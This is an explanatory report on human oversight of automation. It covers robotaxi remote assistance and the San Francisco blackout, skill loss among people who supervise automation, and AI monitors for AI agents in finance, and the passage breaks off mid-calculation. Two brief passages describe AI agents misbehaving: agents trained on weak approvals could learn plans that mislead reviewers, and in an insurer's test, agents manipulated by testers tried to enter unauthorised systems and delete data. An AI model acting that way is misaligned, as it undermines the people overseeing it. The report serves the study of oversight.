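Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which a person far away steers, brakes and accelerates. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, while Tesla allows it as a last resort. Their letters to Markey describe these arrangements:

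| | Waymo | Tesla's driverless service in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | Answers questions and suggests paths | Gives advice, changes the car's path, moves it a short distance or restarts its systems |
| Remote driving | None, though specialists can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | Allowed after other measures fail; the operator takes over at 2 mph or less and can drive at up to 10 mph |
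| Location of staff | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Texas and California |
| Typical one-way delay | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad | Not disclosed |

As of February, Waymo had used its 2 mph tool only in training.

Remote driving can free a car that rejects advice or cannot find a way out by itself, which may save a police officer from having to move it. But it depends much more on the connection, because the operator sees an old picture and the car receives the operator's commands late:

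*distance covered before the car responds = speed × (delay to the operator + reaction time + delay back)*

If a remote operator takes half a second to react and the delay is 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres before it responds, compared with 7 metres with the driver on board. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph (16 km/h), the car travels about 4.5 metres, which is manageable on an empty street but too far if a child is close by.

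The same delay matters much less for advice. If an assistant needs five seconds to study a scene, an extra tenth of a second each way makes little difference, especially when the car is standing still. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the investigation by Senator Markey's office, raises more concern about delay. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. May Mobility's delay can reach 500 milliseconds, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

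Markey's office also objects that about half of Waymo's assistants hold a Philippine driving licence instead of an American one. Waymo says it trains them in local American road rules and reserves the most complex tasks, such as dealing with collisions and police, for a specialised team in the United States. For example, the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

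In a filing with California's utilities commission, Tesla (2026) said it also has remote operators in the San Francisco Bay Area, who back up the Austin service. TechSpot reports that Tesla presents its approach as more reliable than Waymo's, citing the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. That comparison is unfair because, as Electrek points out, Tesla's Bay Area service has a licensed driver behind the wheel, who can cross a junction where the traffic lights are out without asking anyone.

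### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

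Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a later filing with the utilities commission. Signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above their usual level, and assistants fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at intersections. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of an intersection while other drivers swerved around them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

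The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the 829 Waymo cars that entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of all the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency.

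Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Waymo had let passengers finish their trips, and cars that were already stuck still needed help.

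The city's emergency dispatchers also struggled to reach the company. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. The city admits that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout in its records, but the stalled cars clearly caused these delays.

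Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the roads, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's managers could change the whole fleet's behavior, while each remote assistant could release only one car at a time. The managers acted almost an hour after the surge began.

### When many cars need help at once

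Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of just over 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. That can be enough if cars need help at different times, but a blackout causes many cars to need help at once.

A simple queue shows how quickly this overwhelms the staff. Suppose 70 assistants serve 2,500 cars and each request takes one minute, so that they can answer 70 requests a minute. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help, so the request rates here are assumptions:

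*requests per minute = number of cars ÷ minutes between requests from each car*

If every car sends one request an hour, about 42 requests arrive each minute, and the assistants are busy 60% of the time. If a blackout makes a third of the fleet send a request every ten minutes, those 833 cars produce 83 requests a minute and the other 1,667 produce 28, a total of 111. The assistants can answer only 70 a minute, so the queue grows by about 41 requests a minute.

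The queue eventually stops growing because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. If each affected car sends its next request ten minutes after its last answer, the queue levels off at about 500 cars, and each waits roughly seven minutes. Once demand returns to normal, the assistants need about 15 more minutes to clear the backlog.

Waymo's actual workload may be lighter because its cars usually resolve their own requests before anyone answers, but this helps little when the software makes a car wait for confirmation, as it did at dark traffic signals. Also, not all of the 70 assistants can answer every type of request.

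More staff would shorten the queue, but in this example a company would need at least 111 assistants to keep up, and 41 of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Reducing requests is cheaper. If the affected cars sent a request every 40 minutes instead of every 10, the total would fall to about 49 requests a minute, which the original 70 assistants could handle.

Waymo has mostly taken this approach. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information about dark signals and reduces confirmation requests. A sudden rise in such requests also triggers an alert, so managers can act sooner. At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had improved training for hotline staff and begun to rank problems by urgency, according to the SFCTA. The company would not say when it would expand its capacity to respond.

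Sending fewer requests is safe only if the cars rarely needed the answers. If assistants almost always replied that it was safe to go, the confirmations mainly caused delay, but if they stopped a car from entering a dangerous junction once in every thousand requests, removing the check could cause collisions. Waymo could find out by examining the cases in which an assistant's answer changed what the car did, as a clinic examines its reviewers' overrides. Markey asked what share of requests these cases made up, and Waymo treated the figure as a trade secret.

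As a further safeguard, Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre. Taking cars off the road before they stop in traffic is probably the most useful of these measures in a blackout.

Better software can make the mismatch worse if the company cuts staff to match the lower average demand. Suppose improvements reduce ordinary requests to one per car every four hours, or about 10 a minute for the same fleet. Eighteen assistants would be enough on most days. But if a blackout still made a third of the cars send a request every ten minutes, 90 requests would arrive each minute, five times what 18 people could answer.

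Adding staff will not necessarily free cars that are blocking one another. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in a piece for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis in the blackout were stuck behind other robotaxis, so someone may need to free them in a particular order. This is hard for an assistant who handles one car's request and then moves to an unrelated car.

### The school bus in Austin

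A remote assistant's quick answer can also be wrong. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were extended, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the incident from video.

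The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Several human drivers passed the bus before the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles, including the Waymo car, passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The car had correctly stopped, but it moved off after a remote assistant told it, in effect, that it could go. In the formula for human approval, *f* measures this kind of error, in which a reviewer spoils a correct output. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or an assistant without an American licence was to blame. A slow connection seems unlikely to be the main explanation because the stop arms were still extended when the car moved off, and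 the lack of an American licence seems unlikely because the assistant was in Michigan.

Markey's office also argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles reject dangerous advice. That assurance is more convincing for suggested paths than for answers to a vehicle's questions. A car can reject a path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it is much less able to reject an answer when it sent the question because its software was uncertain.

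Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, but two people looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake, as two copies of a program do. A simpler rule would make the car wait until the bus leaves or folds in its stop arms. This would usually delay the car by a minute or two, but a car waiting at a dark junction can block an ambulance, so the two situations need different defaults.

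Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, after Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings of school buses by its cars since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The January case came a month after that recall, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another on 25 March.

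### Police and firefighters as roadside assistance

When remote advice fails, someone has to go to the car. Waymo has its own roadside teams, but emergency workers are often there first. According to San Francisco's fire department, firefighters usually try to direct the car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away.

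At the start of March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer in contact with Waymo needed nearly a minute to disengage the automated system and drive the car into a garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The episode lasted less than three minutes, and the ambulance found another route. In Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), a spokesperson for the ambulance service said the delay had no significant effect on patient care.

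After a fatal gas explosion in Dallas that year, a Waymo car blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the remote worker caused a delay by asking an officer for identification. A company needs some protection against people who pretend to be police to take a car, but it could verify a call from the city's dispatch centre in advance instead of questioning an officer at the scene.

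TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which first responders had to move Waymo cars. In Redwood City, California, a Waymo employee wanted officers to drive a car away and arrange transport for its passenger. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency department, said the city's crews were becoming "a default roadside assistance", according to The Voice of San Francisco. She warned that this could delay help for people whose lives are in danger.

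Waymo told supervisors that it agreed the city's crews should not have this job. It said in a statement quoted in Guessing Headlights' *Confused Waymos Keep Getting in the Way of Emergency Responders* that it had added the manual option at first responders' request and did not intend it as the normal solution. By the time of the blackout, it had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. Training speeds up each removal but also makes it easier for the company to rely on public employees.

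### Critics' proposals and the new rules

Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous systems at George Mason University, argued after the blackout that regulators need to control how robotaxi companies use remote operators, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. In his view, the driving software had worked as designed when it stopped and requested help, but the company had not prepared for so many requests.

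Waymo denies that its cars depend on people to drive them. Its *Advice, not control* stresses that assistants respond to specific requests and that the car can ignore their advice. That answers a concern about remote driving, but Koopman's criticism still applies, because a car waiting for advice can block a street.

California has the most detailed rules. The state's DMV announced them in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The provisions on emergencies took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct cars away from an emergency within two minutes. They must give emergency workers a way to override the automated system and update their plans for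 working with first responders every year. The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote staff, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

The 30-second rule would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on one call a great deal. But it covers calls from first responders, not requests from cars, and a quick answer does not guarantee that the vehicle will be moved quickly. A worker could answer after ten seconds and then spend three minutes asking for identification.

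Police can also now cite a company when its car breaks a traffic law. In ABC7 News's *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman said that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, but that a public count of violations might motivate it.

California's utilities commission regulates passenger services separately and requires robotaxi companies to report stops of two minutes or more. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo refused to make its blackout figures public. The company released them three weeks later. Tesla does not have to report such stops in California because its cars there have drivers and fall outside the programme, according to EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026).

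No federal standard governed remote assistance when Senator Markey published his findings in March 2026. His office said he had asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and was drafting legislation.

San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. Companies would have to consult local agencies on these plans, test them in joint exercises, and disclose where their cars had stopped and for how long. An exercise could simulate a blackout in which hundreds of cars request help at once while dispatchers call the hotline. The city would then know how long the cars and dispatchers wait for a response, before a stopped car blocks an ambulance in a real emergency.

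## How supervising automation erodes attention and skill

Approval screens, kill switches and remote assistance all depend on the person who steps in being able to do the job. That becomes less certain over time, because someone who supervises a machine gets little practice at its work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft, and researchers now apply her argument to AI agents.

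### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge observes that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to people. The operator's job is then to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new output level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and keeps correcting. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often.

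When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the normal actions may not work and the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day. Automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also struggle to judge an automated system's decisions, since companies often install such systems because they decide faster and better than operators do.

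The argument applies most strongly to machines that rarely fail, because their operators get little practice at handling failures. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. The same would be true of an AI agent that improves until its supervisor has only one serious error a year to catch.

### Attention, situation awareness and skill

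Supervising automation can affect a person in three ways, which differ in how fast they develop and what reverses them:

| What declines | How quickly | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: noticing that something has changed | Within about half an hour of uneventful watching | A break or different work |
| Situation awareness: knowing what the system is doing and what will happen next | As soon as the person stops following the work closely | Time to catch up |
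| Skill: being able to do the task | Probably over months or years | Practice with feedback |

Suppose a doctor supervises a clinic's prescription-renewal agent. If her attention lapses, she approves a renewal without noticing an abnormal kidney result on the screen. If she lacks situation awareness when the agent fails, she doesn't know which cases it had already started. If she has lost skill, she may not remember which kidney result makes the drug dangerous, even after reading the whole record carefully.

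Situation awareness can take a long time to build. Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Remote assistants for robotaxis avoid hours of uneventful watching because the car calls them, but they start each request without this background.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

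An experiment at Volvo Cars shows that a supervisor can watch the road and still fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes tests in which 106 drivers each supervised a highly reliable automated car on a closed track for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle.

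These drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle, so they misjudged what would happen next. They had not forgotten how to brake after half an hour, and they were not looking away, so a camera that checks where drivers are looking would have rated them as attentive. The crash rate might be lower on a real road, since people on a test track may assume that the organisers won't let them get hurt.

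In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when the car asked them to and nothing was urgent. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car travels about 60 metres in 2 seconds and more than 800 metres in 26 seconds. Drivers respond faster in an emergency. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of just under three seconds. But designers have to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones, and a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is wrong.

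Drivers also learn to satisfy the system that checks their attention. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, reported on 14 people who drove Teslas with Autopilot for a month. They learned to respond quickly to attention reminders, so the car escalated its warnings less often, but they also did other things more often between reminders. A company that measures its reviewers by how promptly they click could likewise get faster clicks and less attention between them.

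### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly activated MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down. Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilots to correct this. Investigators for a US House of Representatives committee later found that the design assumed a response within about four seconds. A slide shown at a House hearing, based on a Boeing document from June 2018, four months before the first crash, described a ten-second response as catastrophic.

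The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined why pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Boeing had expected them to act immediately and appropriately, without adequately considering how several simultaneous alerts would affect them. Its test pilots had practised overriding MCAS in a simulator in 2016, but Aerospace America reports that Boeing did not test the effect of all the alerts that could accompany a failure. A pilot who has to work out which of several warnings matters will take longer to respond than one who faces a single expected fault.

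The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are weak evidence that automation erodes skill. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and told airlines about it only after the first crash, so the first crew did not know they were supervising it. The second crew flew after that warning, but still faced several alerts at once. The crashes are better evidence that an organisation can overestimate how quickly people will step in, especially if it tests people who know what is coming. A bank could make the same mistake by timing its staff in a kill-switch drill that it has announced in advance.

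### Unaided colonoscopies after AI arrived

Medicine provides some of the most direct evidence on whether people get worse at a task after working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems draw a box around suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

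*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after AI arrived.

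| Type of examination | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall.

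Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Part of the fall may be chance, since the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, also had the largest drop, and an unusually high rate over three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

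Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and skills practised for that long seem unlikely to fade in three months. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had become used to waiting for the AI to draw a box. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI.

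### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill in a Norwegian trial of 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. The difference between before and after was not statistically significant for either group.

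The Norwegian trial does not rule out a modest decline. For experienced doctors, its results are consistent with a fall of about five points, close to the drop in Poland. Those doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and the whole group gained practice during the trial, which could have hidden a decline.

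The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm might therefore be temporary. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study with a design closer to the Polish one, found no decline either. It followed one hospital for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI held steady, although three years of extra experience may have made up for some loss of skill.

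Sánchez classifies the Polish result as a "signal", meaning it suggests a hypothesis but does not establish it. That seems right, particularly given the Norwegian and Japanese results. The evidence so far does not show that a few months of AI assistance causes lasting loss of skill in experienced doctors. It is much less informative about people who use AI for a decade or never learned to work without it.

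### Whether overseeing AI agents degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs as follows:

1. Agents produce more plans and actions than a person can properly review.
2. Overseers therefore take shortcuts and pay less attention.
3. Because they now do less of the work and less of the thinking, their judgement and skill decline.
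4. They become less able to catch the agent's errors, especially rare ones.
5. Developers may then train agents on those overseers' approvals, which rewards agents for plans that are easy to approve.

Direct evidence for the first two steps comes mostly from programming. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In Anthropic's test of approval requests, testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which also supports the second step. These findings concern attention and effort during the work, and a rest might reverse the effects.

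The evidence for the third step comes mainly from other kinds of automation and from chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. That may only reflect how much effort they were making at the time, and it does not show that they would later supervise an agent badly. Some developers say that reviewing an agent's work has dulled their abilities, but people can misjudge changes in their own ability. A direct test would follow people who oversee agents for a year and compare their unaided work with that of similar people who had not overseen agents. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on this kind of decline.

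The fourth step follows if the third is true, since a reviewer who no longer knows the work will miss errors that take knowledge of it to spot. The fifth, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a possible feedback loop, is a plausible risk, but it depends on how developers use the approvals. A developer who checks approvals against an independent measure of quality could avoid rewarding the agent for misleading its reviewers.

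Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise a sequence of actions that is still unfolding. This difference is a good reason to expect that people will find it harder to adapt to agents, but not that they will fail. Programmers who oversee agents may also gain skills they did not need before, such as writing better tests.

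### Practice, simulators, rotation and workload caps

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies from earlier research but do not test them on people who oversee agents. How well each remedy might work depends on whether the problem is attention, situation awareness or skill.

**Unaided practice** is meant to preserve skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally, according to The Straits Times. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off and measure doctors' performance separately with and without it.

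The Polish data raise a doubt about this remedy. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did 648 of 1,382 examinations (47%) without it, far more unaided practice than most employers would schedule. If AI caused the fall in detection, that practice did not prevent it. One possible reason is that a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. A hospital could record unaided examinations, run the AI on the recordings and show doctors what they may have missed.

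Unaided practice also provides little experience of rare problems:

*working days between rare cases = 1 ÷ (cases per day × share of cases with the problem)*

Suppose one prescription renewal in a thousand involves a dangerous drug combination. A doctor who handles 40 renewals a day sees such a case about every 25 working days. If an agent takes over and the doctor practises on two renewals a day, the gap grows to 500 working days, or about two years.

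**Simulator training** can fill that gap by presenting rare cases as often as the trainer likes. Bainbridge thought that a simple simulator could teach the basic behavior of a process, but that learning fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. She pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Boeing's tests show how a simulation can mislead if it leaves out the confusion of a real failure. A clinic has an easier task than an airline because it can replay old cases, including errors that doctors discovered later, and mix them with harmless cases.

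Rotating the people who supervise agents helps with attention, but it can harm situation awareness. Suppose a company changes the person watching its trading agents every 30 minutes, to stay within the limit Bainbridge describes. If each new watcher needs 15 minutes to understand the agents' positions, the person on duty lacks a full picture half the time. The company can fix this by having each watcher arrive 15 minutes early, but its staff costs then rise by half, because it pays for 45 minutes of work for every 30 minutes of watching. Rotation is cheaper when the new watcher can catch up quickly, for instance because each case is separate.

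Workload caps help a supervisor who gets 90 requests an hour, but not one who gets a single request an hour and has too little to do. Bainbridge cites research in which an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator, while people did better by hand when they had only one simple thing to control. An underused supervisor may need other work, and an alarm that calls them back. Caps also do not help maintain skill if supervisors still receive the agent's answer with every case.

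Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers use planted errors to decide when someone needs a break or retraining. They acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers might misuse in performance reviews. Bainbridge warned against making the machine itself fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A planted error avoids some of this loss of trust if the software tells the reviewer soon afterwards that it was a test.

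### Which skills people can let go

Some loss of skill may be acceptable. In a letter, Van de Sande and colleagues call the change "skill reallocation", in which people practise part of a task less once a tool reliably does it, and turn their attention to other parts. They compare this with the use of calculators and autopilots. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps might spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Replying to this letter and others, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

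Whether patients benefit overall depends on how often the AI is available. Let *b* be the detection rate before AI, *a* the rate with AI, and *c* the unaided rate after doctors have come to rely on it. If *a* is higher than *b*, the average rate improves when:

*share of examinations with AI > (b − c) ÷ (a − c)*

Suppose a hospital's adenoma detection rate was 28% before it adopted AI, and is now 33% in examinations with AI and 22% in those without it. Patients benefit on average if the hospital uses AI in more than 55% of examinations. A five-point gain is realistic. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, where detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell slightly at the others.

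The AI in that study did not improve detection of sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancerous. Doctors therefore still need to find these themselves, even if they rely on the AI for ordinary adenomas. An organisation has to decide separately for each part of a job whether to rely on AI, and keep the skills that cover what it misses.

An organisation deciding whether to let a skill go also has to consider what happens when the machine fails. If the AI in a colonoscopy room breaks down, the hospital can usually postpone the examination, but an aircraft in flight has to stay under control. Bainbridge argued that if a failure can become dangerous within seconds, the response must be automatic whatever it costs, and that if this is impossible and the consequences are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. An organisation that lets a skill go can no longer rely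 on the people who used to have it to take over, so it needs another fallback, such as a second system or a safe way to stop.

The decision is harder for people who are still learning. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators supervised the automated plants of her time with skills that later generations could not be expected to have. An editorial that Calafiore describes warns that trainees could come to rely on AI, which would hide their weaknesses until someone takes it away. But in a Polish study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees taught with AI did better in later colonoscopies.

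A clinic that uses a renewal agent will face this problem when its current doctors retire. Their replacements may have approved thousands of renewals without ever deciding one on their own. The clinic could have new doctors handle renewals without the agent for their first few months, with an experienced colleague checking their decisions, but it has to start while it still employs such a colleague.

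## Using AI to monitor AI agents

People lose focus within about half an hour of uneventful watching, so some regulators and companies want software to do the watching. An automated monitor follows everything an AI agent does as it happens, while people set the agent's limits, handle the cases that the monitor passes to them and audit the results. Unlike a gate, which checks an action before it takes effect, a monitor can react to a pattern that builds up over many steps.

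### What the Financial Stability Board proposed

The idea of using AI to monitor AI agents entered international guidance for finance in the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published this draft for consultation on 10 June. The draft contains 12 voluntary practices for banks, insurers and other firms. It describes real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions as impractical once a firm uses many agents, because an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them.

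The draft describes six forms of human oversight, including approval of every decision and a kill switch. The proposal for automated monitoring consists of two others. With "AI in the loop", software watches performance and people respond to its alerts. With a "human in command", people decide how much freedom a system has and set its limits, but do not approve its individual decisions. The board considers this second form suitable for highly autonomous systems such as agents.

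The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the Board as recommending that banks supplement human oversight with AI. The Board's draft is more cautious, stating that in some cases monitoring "may need to be continuous or performed by AI". It also suggests human approval for agents' transactions above a certain value, and it holds firms and individuals accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

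The final report was published on 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The board also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that they do not reason like humans. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the practices remain voluntary. Neither article mentions a change to the passages on automated monitoring. A firm can use both methods, requiring human approval for its riskiest actions and an automated monitor for the many others that nobody approves.

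### How a monitor works

Suppose a bank uses an agent to change customers' addresses. The agent normally opens one or two records per request, but during one request it starts opening a new record every two seconds.

The monitor first needs a log of the agent's actions. The Financial Stability Board suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, and the final outcome, including whether the agent considered the task a success. It recommends watching closely for agents that open more records than the task requires. DIGIT describes a test at a large life insurer in which testers manipulated agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. A monitor that read only the agents' final answers could have missed these attempts.

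**Scoring.** The monitor then estimates how likely it is that something is wrong. The simplest method compares the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern, and 40 records for one request is far outside that pattern. This method takes little computing power and is easy to check, but it will not detect an agent changing the wrong customer's address, because that looks like any other change. A language model that reads both the request and the log could detect the mismatch, though its errors are harder to predict.

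**Alerting.** A score above a threshold sends the case to a person. The Financial Stability Board prefers thresholds that firms set before they see the results, since it is easy to decide afterwards that a poor result was acceptable. A bank could derive its threshold from costs:

*alert if chance of harm > cost of a review ÷ loss that the review would prevent*

If a review costs $5 and a wrong address would cost the bank $500, the monitor should alert someone when the chance of harm exceeds 1%. For a data leak that would cost $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%. These thresholds work only if the monitor's scores are accurate probabilities. For example, about one in a hundred actions with a score of 1% should turn out to be harmful. The bank has to check this against past cases.

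The agent will open another 450 records if it keeps working while the monitor waits 15 minutes for a reply. For a score this high, the monitor should pause the agent before alerting a person. For a mildly unusual address change, it can let the agent continue and pass the alert to a second employee if the first does not respond. The bank might also restrict the agent only partly, by withdrawing its access to customer records but letting it keep answering general questions.

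If the monitor breaks, it sends no alerts, just as it would if it had found no problems. The bank can have the monitor send a signal every minute and restrict the agent if the signal stops.

### A thousand false alerts for nine true ones

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That sounds accurate, but the monitor raises nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones:

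*true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9*

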